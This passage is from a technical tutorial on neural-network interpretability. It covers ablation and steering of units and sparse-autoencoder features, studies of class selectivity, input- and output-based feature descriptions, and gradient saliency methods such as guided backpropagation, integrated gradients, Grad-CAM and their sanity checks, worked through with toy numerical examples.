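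How much it matters whether different SAEs find the same features depends on the claim. Some researchers have hoped to check that a model will never lie by listing every feature in it. This requires a complete list, and two SAEs that disagree on more than half of their features can't both provide one. A researcher who wants to flag one known kind of input needs only one feature that responds to it reliably, and can test for this on new data.

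## What activates a unit or feature, and what it changes in the output

To explain or change a network's output, a researcher needs to know both what activates a unit or feature and what happens in later layers when it is active.

### Ablation and steering

Researchers study a unit's effect on the output by changing its activation and then running the rest of the network. Ablation switches the unit off, usually by holding its activation at zero. Steering raises or lowers the activation. Both are easy to work out in the toy tiger network, where $h_1$ responds to stripes plus fur and $h_2$ to grass.

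| Change | Scores on the tiger photograph | Scores on the duller photograph |
|---|---|---|
| None | tiger 2.6, tabby 1.4 | tiger 0.8, tabby 0.8 |
| Ablate $h_1$ | tiger 0.8, tabby 0.8 | tiger 0.8, tabby 0.8 |
| Ablate $h_2$ | tiger 1.8, tabby 0.6 | tiger 0, tabby 0 |
| Raise $h_1$ by 1 | tiger 5.6, tabby 2.4 | tiger 3.8, tabby 1.8 |

On the tiger photograph, ablating $h_1$ removes the tiger's whole lead over the tabby, while ablating $h_2$ leaves the lead unchanged. On the duller photograph, ablating $h_1$ changes nothing because $h_1$ is already zero, but steering it up by 1 puts the tiger 2 points ahead. Ablation measures what a unit contributes on a particular input, while steering can also reveal effects that the unit doesn't have on that input.

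Changing a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature means moving the layer's activations along that feature's direction. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, use

$$a' = a + (\gamma - 1)\,z_j\,d_j,$$

where $a$ is the list of activations, $z_j$ is the feature's activation and $d_j$ is its direction. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves it alone, and larger values amplify it. The formula edits the original activations instead of replacing them with the SAE's reconstruction, so the SAE's errors don't get mixed up with the feature's effect. It does nothing when $z_j$ is zero, which is why many steering methods add a fixed amount of the direction instead.

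A unit can be important even if ablating it has little effect, because other parts of the network may make up for its loss. Suppose that units A and B both detect snow, and that a later unit computes $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - A - B)$. On a snowy photograph, A and B are both 1, and the later unit outputs 1. It still outputs 1 if a researcher ablates only A or only B, so each looks irrelevant when tested alone, but it outputs 0 if both are ablated.

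Ablating one component can also change how others behave. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point to experiments on language models in which later components partly compensated for ablated attention heads, by an amount that varied from input to input. Such compensation can make a component seem less important than it is. Ablation can also exaggerate a component's role. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once because it also disturbs the circuits downstream, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover.

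### Selective units and overall accuracy

In 2018 an ablation experiment cast doubt on whether the units that are easiest to describe matter much to a network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, gave each unit a class selectivity score,

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

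where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all the other classes. A unit that averages 9 on one class and 1 on the rest scores 0.8. A unit that is active only on a single class scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues then ablated units one at a time and measured how much the network's loss rose. If selective units contributed most to performance, selectivity and the rise in loss should be strongly correlated. In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation was only 0.095. In a CNN trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so ablating the more selective feature maps tended to raise the loss less. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units, or finding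 the inputs that maximise their activation, could be misleading. They also noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, and that the result might not hold for units selective for other features.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) ran similar ablations but measured the effect on each class separately. In a version of AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, ablating a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Each class has 200 test images, so a 23-point loss in one of the 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

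For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, ablating the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Some of these drops could be due to chance, since each is the worst result among 365 classes, but the damaged classes matched what the units responded to. Ablating a waterfall unit, for example, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also reduced it for fountains and hot springs. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to the overall damage from ablating it, but found that it predicts the damage to the worst-affected class well.

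### The snow unit

Bau and colleagues took the same approach with their own scene classifier, the one with the airplane unit. For each class, they measured how well the network could tell that class from all the others, which gives 50% for guessing. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Ablating the snow unit alone lowered accuracy on ski resorts by 9–10%, according to Feucht and Bau. Removing larger groups from the last convolutional layer, which has 512 units, had these effects:

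| Units removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (guessing: 50%) | Choosing among all 365 classes (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing the four units for snow, mountains, houses and trees reduced accuracy on ski resorts to 64.0%. The researchers ranked the units on training images and measured the drop in accuracy on other images, so the ranking did not just reflect chance patterns in the test set. Removing the 20 most important units for each class in turn reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average.

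These results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues because the two groups measured different effects. A unit can be vital for recognizing ski resorts and have almost no effect on a loss averaged over every class. "Selective" can also mean selective for a concept or selective for a class. A perfect snow detector would be active on ski resorts and presumably on several other snowy scenes, so it would be very selective for snow but only moderately selective for any one class. Bau and colleagues found that the units that best match a nameable concept tend to be important for many classes, and such units rank low on class selectivity.

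### Networks trained without selective units

Ablation can only test a network that learned its task with the unit in place. To find out whether networks need to learn selective units at all, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, added the average selectivity of all units to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \times \text{average selectivity}.$$

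A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. Penalising selectivity raised ResNet18's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by over 2%. In another network, trained on CIFAR-10, the penalty could cut average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, or by a factor of about 20 with a loss of around 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested. The penalty also mostly suppressed selectivity in combinations of units, rather than just moving it there from single units.

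This is good evidence that an image classifier can manage without class-selective units. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary classifiers don't need them, because they may depend on units that a differently trained network never developed. Leavitt and Morcos at Facebook AI (2020) asked whether selectivity helps a network work or is only a byproduct. The snow unit doesn't seem to be only a byproduct, because removing it made the network worse at recognising ski resorts.

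Groups of selective units can also affect the output of more recent networks. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports that suppressing the most selective 10% of face-selective units in a vision encoder impaired the model's recognition of faces in particular. Artificially activating the face-selective units made the model report faces more often.

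Dipani and Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, looked for units selective for faces, bodies or scenes in 35 trained networks, using the images neuroscientists use to locate brain regions selective for these categories. Trained networks reliably had these units, and untrained ones did not. They then tested how well the networks' activations predicted brain scans of people looking at photographs, rather than how the units affected the networks' own answers. Leaving out the selective units hardly affected the predictions, and using only the selective units made them much worse.

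Hu and colleagues, who include Murty, cite this study as evidence that selectivity is a poor predictor of importance for a network's task, but the experiment doesn't support that reading. Dipani and Murty removed the units from the data used to predict brain activity, not from a running network, and they fitted a new prediction model after each removal. Other units that carry similar information could therefore fully compensate for the removed ones. The result shows that information about faces is spread widely through these networks, but not whether the networks use their face units to recognise faces.

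### Descriptions from inputs and from outputs

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested whether the descriptions that language models write from activating texts also predict what a feature does to the output. They studied 9,600 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 Small, along with 2,560 neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A language model, GPT-4o mini, wrote descriptions from three kinds of evidence:

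- **Activating examples:** the texts that activate the feature most strongly.
- **Vocabulary projection:** the tokens that the feature's direction favours or disfavours most. The researchers apply the model's final normalisation to the direction $v$ and multiply the result by the matrix $W_U$ that normally turns the residual stream into token scores, giving $W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v)$. This needs no text at all, but it skips every layer between the feature and the output.
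- **Token change:** the tokens whose scores change most when the researchers hold the feature at a high value on 32 random excerpts.

For the input test, another language model read a description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more strongly on average than the other five. It failed if the feature stayed at zero on all ten.

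For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think". They used three prompts at four amplification strengths, which gave 12 short texts, and produced 12 more for each of two random features. A language model then had to pick which of the three sets fitted the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

Descriptions from activating examples did better on the input test, while the two output-based methods did better on the output test. Each method was expected to do better on the test closest to its own evidence, but the gaps on both tests were often large, up to 15–30%, which shows how much either kind of description can leave out. Combining all three kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests.

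Describing a feature by both its inputs and its outputs helps explain what it does. For example, one feature activates mainly on text about business and financial competition, so a description based on inputs would be something like "business rivalry". Amplifying it makes the model produce words related to war, so a description based on outputs would be "war". Together, the descriptions suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

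Such cases are fairly common. The researchers compared descriptions from activating examples with those from vocabulary projection for 100 Gemma 2 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar in 41% of cases. In 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, as in the war example, and in another 23%, the vocabulary projection description was a broader version of the other. In the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear relation.

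Output-based evidence can also correct mistakes about what activates a feature. Some SAE features look "dead" because no text in a large collection activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote new prompts for 1,850 of these features, based on the tokens that each one promotes or suppresses. The prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream and 9.1% of those in MLP layers. Many features activated on a prompt containing only a start-of-text marker and a single token.

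The output test holds a feature at a high value on every token, which may never happen with ordinary text. A description can therefore pass the test by correctly predicting an effect that never occurs in normal use.

### Choosing a feature to steer

Amplifying a feature that activates on the word "hair" often fails to make a model write about hair. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) show why in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They gave SAE features in Gemma 2 two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that vocabulary projection ranks highest for the feature. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear among these 20. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature after a neutral opening ("In my experience,") raises the probability and rank of the best-placed of these 20 tokens.

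A feature in layer 8 had "primary" as its top token, with an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to 0. Moderate steering did nothing useful, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had "hair" as its top token, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. The model wrote about a girl in a crowd and her messy hair when this feature was steered by the right amount.

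Few features scored highly on both measures. Features with high input scores were mostly in the first half of the network, while those with high output scores were mostly in the last third. This makes sense if early layers mainly identify what the text contains and late layers mainly prepare the next token.

Keeping only features with high output scores roughly doubled how often the steered text contained the intended tokens, while discarding features at random made no real difference. This measure is slightly circular because it counts the same tokens that the output score uses. Gains were smaller on AxBench, an independent benchmark, where selecting by output score raised the result from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, but on AxBench that holds only against the lower SAE scores originally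 reported with the benchmark. Part of that improvement must therefore come from something other than the selection. Prompting the model instead of steering it still scored higher, at about 1.07.

### Steering a network that sees a blank image

The same idea can describe features in vision models, even though an image encoder produces no words. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) used systems in which a language model answers questions about an image encoder's output. They gave the encoder a plain white image, added one SAE feature's direction at every position, and asked the language model what it saw. Since the image was blank, anything specific in the answer should come from the feature.

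One way to test a description is to generate images from it and check how often they activate the feature more strongly than random photographs do. For the encoder of Gemma 3, descriptions from steering scored 67.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Descriptions from the images that most activated the feature, with heat maps showing where it was active, scored 79.1%. A hybrid method that steered the encoder while showing it those images scored highest, at 83.8%. This test measures what activates a feature, so the lower score for steering doesn't mean that its descriptions are wrong about the feature's effect on the output.

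Steering was better than top images at separating a feature from its usual surroundings. For one feature, the top images produced the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering produced a description of dense, thin branches with berries. Among the 300 features on which the two methods' scores differed most, descriptions from top images with heat maps named an animal instead of a background in 125 cases. Hiding everything outside the active region reduced this to 23, so a simpler method than steering can fix much of the problem.

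Gu and colleagues turn the edited activations back into a picture without using a language model. Two of their features activated on nearly identical images and regions, but changing one affected whether a pattern was present, while changing the other affected how dense it was. They then asked a language model which of two similar photographs would activate a feature more. On photographs of birds, it was right 66.3% of the time with top-activating examples and 68.2% when it also saw the edited pictures. Adding examples of low activation instead raised accuracy to 73.0%, and using all three gave 74.8%. On ImageNet, the edited pictures sometimes made the predictions worse. A separate decoder draws these pictures, so the change they show may differ from how the network's own later layers use it.

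### What a full description contains

A full description of a unit or feature includes the inputs that activate it, even weakly, and the dataset on which the researcher checked this. It also includes which output changes, by how much, and on which inputs. The reader needs to know whether the researcher switched the feature off or amplified it and, if it was amplified, whether real inputs ever produce activations that high. "Removing the snow unit lowers accuracy on ski resorts" is more informative than "the snow unit is important", because removing the unit barely changes accuracy over all classes.

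Even this may not establish the feature's role. Hu and colleagues distinguish showing that a component affects the output from showing what role it plays, since different roles could produce the same effect. They recommend stating the proposed role precisely enough to predict what an intervention should change and what it should leave unchanged.

If the war feature promotes "war" in text about business competition, as its description says, ablating it should lower the probability of "war" after "the two supermarkets are locked in a price". Ablation should make little difference in a history of the Napoleonic Wars, where the feature should be mostly inactive. If the probability doesn't fall in the supermarket sentence, the description may be wrong, or another feature may be promoting the same word. Ablating the likely substitutes together with the war feature would help to distinguish these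 two explanations.

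## Class scores and gradient saliency maps

Researchers can ablate pixels as well as hidden units. Zeiler and Fergus did this by sliding a grey square across a photograph, but their method requires running the network again for every position of the square. A gradient saliency map uses a single backward pass to estimate how every pixel affects a class score.

### Deriving the map

Close to one photograph $I_0$, a linear function approximates even a very complicated class score:

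$$S_c(I) \approx S_c(I_0) + w \cdot (I - I_0),$$

where $w$ is the input gradient at $I_0$. This is the first-order Taylor expansion. It multiplies the change in each pixel value by the derivative of the score with respect to that value, then adds up the results. For images close to $I_0$, Simonyan and colleagues interpreted the entries of $w$ like the weights of a linear model.

For the tiger photograph in the toy network, the approximation is

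$$\text{tiger} \approx 2.6 + 3\,\Delta\text{stripes} + \Delta\text{grass} + 3\,\Delta\text{fur},$$

where $\Delta$ stands for a change from the photograph's own value. Raising stripes by 0.1 gives 2.9, which is exactly right. Removing the stripes and fur completely gives −2.2, but the true score is 0.8, because $h_1$ switches off partway and can't fall below zero.

To compute $w$, back-propagation starts with a 1 at the neuron for class $c$ and a 0 at every other class neuron. Convolutional and fully connected layers multiply the incoming values by their weights. A ReLU passes a value on only if its neuron was active, and a max-pooling layer sends each value to the position that had the largest activation. The values that reach the pixels are the entries of $w$. In the toy network, the 1 at the tiger score becomes 3 at $h_1$ and 1 at $h_2$, and then 3 at stripes, 1 at grass and 3 at fur.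 Estimating the same derivatives by changing one input value at a time would take about 150,000 runs of the network for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

### Sensitivity and contribution

A derivative measures the score's sensitivity to a pixel, while contribution is how much of the score the pixel supplied. The two can differ completely even in a linear model. Suppose that an image has two pixels, with values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and that

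$$S = 5x_1 + x_2, \qquad x = (0,\ 0.8).$$

Suppose an image has two pixels with values x₁ and x₂, and the class score is 5x₁ + x₂. If the first pixel is black (0) and the second is 0.8, the score is 0.8. The gradient is (5, 1), so a saliency map is brightest at the first pixel, even though the second contributes the entire score. Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by its pixel value, which gives the pixels' contributions of 0 and 0.8.

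A pixel's contribution also depends on which image we compare against. The black pixel contributes nothing compared with a black image. Compared with a white image, which would score 6, the black pixel lowers the score by 5 and the other pixel by 0.2.

### Three rules at a ReLU

Gradient saliency maps of deep networks tend to look noisy. Two well-known methods produce cleaner pictures by changing the backward pass at each ReLU. Zeiler and Fergus built the first, DeconvNet, to explain the activation of a feature map rather than a class score. It keeps one activation in a layer, sets the others to zero and runs the network in reverse. At each layer, it puts pooled values back where the maxima were, sets negative values to zero and applies the flipped filters. Simonyan and colleagues showed that these steps match ordinary back-propagation except at the ReLU.

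The second method is guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced because DeconvNet worked poorly on their network without max-pooling. The three rules are:

- **Gradient:** pass the value down if the ReLU's input was positive.
- **DeconvNet:** pass the value down if the value itself is positive.
- **Guided backpropagation:** pass the value down only if both are positive.

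We can see the difference at one unit by adding a third class, lion, to the toy network. Its score is $h_2 - 2h_1$, so stripes lower it. The input to the ReLU of $h_1$ is 0.6 for the tiger photograph and −0.5 for the duller photograph. The last three columns give the value each rule passes down through $h_1$.

| Photograph and class | ReLU input | Value arriving from the class score | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
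|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger photograph, tiger | 0.6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tiger photograph, lion | 0.6 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Duller photograph, tiger | −0.5 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Duller photograph, lion | −0.5 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the lion class on the tiger photograph, the true gradient is (−2, 1, −2). Both modified methods give (0, 1, 0), which does not show that stripes lower the score. For the tiger class on the duller photograph, DeconvNet gives (3, 1, 3), although a small change to the stripes or fur would not affect the score. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that neither modified method computes a true gradient.

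### Integrated gradients

Another weakness of gradients is that they can be zero for an input that affects the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

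Their method, integrated gradients, measures the contribution of each input relative to a baseline $x'$, usually a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the photograph and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha,$$

where $F$ is the target. For $f$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough to approximate the integral.

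The attributions always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. On the tiger photograph with a baseline of zero, $h_1$ is active only for the last 37.5% of the path:

| Method | Stripes | Grass | Fur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Gradient × input | 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.125 | 0.8 | 0.675 | 2.6 |

Only the integrated gradients values add up to the tiger score of 2.6. They also rank grass above fur, while the other two methods rank fur higher.

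Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths from the baseline to the input satisfy the same axioms, except possibly symmetry. Symmetry requires inputs with identical roles and values to receive equal attributions. The straight line is the only single path that guarantees it, but averaging over several paths can satisfy it too. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3, the straight line from zero gives all the credit to $x_1$. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over every order of switching the inputs on, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these two answers is somewhat subjective.

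The attributions also depend on the baseline. An input that equals its baseline value always receives an attribution of zero, so with a black baseline the method can't highlight a pure black pixel, even if the network relies heavily on that pixel being black.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stop the backward pass at a late convolutional layer, where units respond to larger parts of objects. If $A^k$ is the $k$th feature map, with $Z$ positions, the method gives it the weight

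$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

and produces the map

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

Each weight is the average sensitivity of the class score to one feature map. Multiplying the weight by the map's activations gives something closer to the map's contribution to the score. The final ReLU removes regions that count against the class. The resulting heatmap is coarse (14 by 14 for VGG-16), so the method enlarges it to the size of the input image.

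For example, a photograph might show a cat on the left and a dog on the right. One feature map has the value 4 over the cat and 0 over the dog, and another has 0 over the cat and 2 over the dog. If the weights for "tabby" are 0.5 and −0.25, the tabby map is 2 over the cat and 0 over the dog. If the weights for "boxer" are −0.25 and 1, the boxer map is 0 over the cat and 2 over the dog. But a second cat class with weights of 0.4 and 0 would have the same map as "tabby" after rescaling.

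For finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map. They call the result Guided Grad-CAM.

### Changing the class

A map that explains the score of one class should usually change when we choose a different class. Selvaraju and colleagues wrote that the older pixel-level methods, including the plain gradient, produce nearly identical maps for different classes. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, found that this is true of DeconvNet and guided backpropagation but not of the gradient. They gave VGG-16 a photograph of a tabby and computed maps for the highest-scoring class and for several randomly chosen ones. The gradient maps changed greatly, while the DeconvNet and guided backpropagation maps hardly changed.

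They then took 10,000 ImageNet photographs, chose two classes at random for each, and measured the distance between the two maps. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for the other two methods. However, the same was true in a VGG-16 with random weights, which had learned nothing about any class. Two unrelated patterns of noise are also far apart, so a large distance doesn't show that the maps highlight the evidence for their classes. A small distance is more informative, because a map that barely changes can't explain why one class scored higher than another.

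Nie and colleagues also changed a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the DeconvNet and guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same, as expected if they mainly reproduce the picture.

### Why guided backpropagation returns the picture

Nie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class we choose. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

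- The network has three layers: the input, one convolutional layer with ReLU, and a fully connected layer that outputs the class scores.
- All weights are independent random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero.
- The number of filters is sufficiently large.

A small example shows why this happens. Suppose a patch of the image has two pixels with the values (1, 0), and four filters are equally common: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The weight from each filter to the class score is +1 as often as −1.

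Only the first two filters, (1, 1) and (1, −1), activate on this patch. Guided backpropagation uses only these two and ignores negative class weights, so it gives their average, (1, 0), which is the patch itself. The plain gradient also uses only the active filters, but the positive and negative class weights cancel. DeconvNet ignores negative class weights but uses all four filters, which cancel one another. With many random filters, the same thing happens at every patch, so guided backpropagation rebuilds the image while the other two methods give noise. Adding max-pooling makes DeconvNet behave much like guided backpropagation, because pooling tends to select active filters.

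Small filters matter because averaging out a small patch takes fewer random draws. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours are enough to keep the error below 0.1. A random network without convolutions gave a worse picture even with 70,000 hidden units than a network with 64 convolutional filters.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to trained networks, because their weights are not independent random numbers. For these networks, the argument is that trained filters remove some patches, such as plain background, and the method returns the rest. This is supported by an experiment on VGG-16 in which guided backpropagation produced almost the same map with trained convolutional layers and random fully connected layers as it did with the fully trained network. The fully connected layers turn the feature maps into class scores, so a map that hardly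 depends on them can contain little information about the choice of class.

### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested saliency maps by changing the network instead of the class. They first replaced the trained weights of Inception v3 with random ones, starting at the output and working down through 17 blocks, and compared each new map with the original. They also trained networks on images of digits and clothing with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the labels, then compared their maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels. A map that stays the same in either test is no use for finding out what a network has learned.

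The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. Both methods multiply gradients by the image, so the outline of a bird remained visible even after the researchers randomised several blocks of the network. But the positive and negative values in the maps stopped correlating with the original ones almost immediately.

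Adebayo and colleagues compared the insensitive maps to the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. They also showed how a convolutional network can act like an edge detector. In a network with one random filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. The pattern of active ReLUs is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge.

The tests have drawn several objections, the first about how to compare maps. In *A Note about*, a reply to an early version of the work, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) pointed out that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives all of these pixels zero in any network, which makes two maps look similar. Leaving these pixels out lowered the correlation between maps from nearly 1 to about 0.4, and keeping the signs lowered it to 0. This supports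 the method's values, but not the common practice of drawing them without their signs.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images affects which methods pass the sanity checks. If a picture contains one centred object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mostly to that object. They therefore put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. In their examples, guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted both objects for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one.

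This is compatible with the results of Nie and colleagues, because a method can depend on the network without depending on the class. For example, training could have made the convolutional layers unresponsive to baboons, and the map would then leave them out whichever class we chose.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change when network layers are randomised. They proved that maps of unrelated noise get nearly the best possible score on a standard measure of image similarity, so the ranking favours noisy methods such as the gradient. They also showed that strong activations in the layers not yet randomised usually remain influential after randomisation, so an accurate map should keep some of its structure.

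In a different test, they replaced the 30 most highlighted regions of each photograph with blurred copies and recorded how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation outperformed the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. But blurring the main object will lower the predicted class's score even if the map would have looked the same for any other class, so this result doesn't show that guided backpropagation is class-sensitive.

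Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only as a pass-or-fail check. It remains a reasonable minimum requirement when used that way. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to randomised weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a newer kind of image classifier.

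### The two most likely classes

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested saliency methods by comparing the maps for a network's two highest-scoring classes, which is a harder test than telling a cat from a dog in the same photograph. They sampled 1,000 ImageNet photographs for each of four networks, kept those that the network classified correctly, and measured what proportion of the top 5% of pixels the two maps shared. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50%, a lenient threshold given that two random selections would overlap by about 5%.

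| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Ablation-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| LayerCAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Score-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| CASE | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The first five methods all combine feature maps but weight them differently. Grad-CAM, which passed the randomisation tests, failed on three of the four networks. It passed on DenseNet at the last convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 channels were active for a typical class, but failed at the normalisation layer just after it. Only Score-CAM and CASE still passed at that layer.

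High overlap can be correct, because the two top classes are often similar, such as two breeds of dog, and the dog's head may be the main evidence for both. A heat map shows only where the evidence is, so it can't distinguish two classes that depend on different features of the same head.

The researchers' own method, CASE, finds the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target class and averages their gradients at the chosen layer. It then removes the part of the target's gradient that points in the same direction as this average. CASE therefore explains what distinguishes the target class from those three classes, rather than what raises its score. It was likely to do well on a test of overlap because it removes what similar classes share.

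Those distinctive regions do not always affect the network's confidence the most. On VGG, masking the top 5% of pixels ranked by CASE lowered the probability of the correct class by 0.132 on average, compared with 0.154 for LayerCAM and 0.147 for Score-CAM. The paper's discussion also lists Grad-CAM++ as beating CASE, but the reported drop for Grad-CAM++ is only 0.102.

### Outlining the object

People often judge a saliency map by how well it picks out the object. Simonyan and colleagues entered their gradient maps in a 2013 competition to name the object in a photograph and draw a box around it, with five guesses allowed. Their error rate was 46.4%, although they trained their network only on image labels, without boxes. The winning team trained on boxes and had an error rate of 29.9%. Simonyan and colleagues' result is good evidence that the gradient contains information about where objects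 are.

A saliency map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, so Simonyan and colleagues used a separate segmentation algorithm to find the rest. They gave it the colours of the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency as a sample of the object, and the colours of the 30% with the lowest as a sample of the background.

Even a perfect outline of the object would be little evidence of how the network made its decision. The competition compares a box with the object's true position, which is the same whether the network recognised a husky by its face, its fur or the snow around it. Guided backpropagation can produce a crisp image of a dog that looks almost the same for "husky" and "teapot", and an edge detector can produce a crisp image of the dog without any network.

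Judging maps by the object's outline can also penalise a correct explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf beneath it. If the network uses leaves to recognise these butterflies, a map that highlighted only the butterfly would match the outline better but explain the score less accurately.

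## Class score, class probability and the choice between two classes

The question "Why did the network classify this photograph as a husky?" can be about the husky score, the probability of "husky", or husky's margin over a rival class such as shih-tzu. Each target has its own gradient and therefore its own saliency map.

### How the three targets are related

For a class $c$ with score $S_c$ and probability $P_c$, differentiating the softmax function gives

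$$\nabla P_c = P_c(1-P_c)\sum_{s\neq c}\alpha_s\,\nabla(S_c - S_s), \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{P_s}{1-P_c},$$

where $\alpha_s$ is the share that rival $s$ takes of the probability left over by class $c$. These shares add up to one. The gradient of a probability is therefore a weighted average of the gradients of all the margins, multiplied by $P_c(1-P_c)$, and the strongest rivals get the most weight.

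In the earlier example of a cat photograph that a classifier labelled "car", the scores were 5.1 for car, 3.2 for cat and −1.7 for frog. Cat gets more than 99% of the probability not assigned to car, so explaining the car probability is almost the same as explaining why car beat cat. Explaining the car score is different, because the gradient of that score doesn't involve the cat score. In the toy tiger network, if tiger and tabby are the only two classes, grass affects neither the tiger's probability nor its margin over the tabby.

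### Why researchers often choose the score

A search for an image that raises a class's probability can succeed just by lowering the scores of other classes, which is why Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class score instead. Suppose an image scores 2.6 for tiger and 1.4 for tabby, which gives tiger a probability of 0.77. Lowering the tiger score to 1.6 and the tabby score to −3 raises this probability to 0.99, although the image now has less of what raises the tiger score. Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximising the probability, but the class was not prominent in the resulting images.

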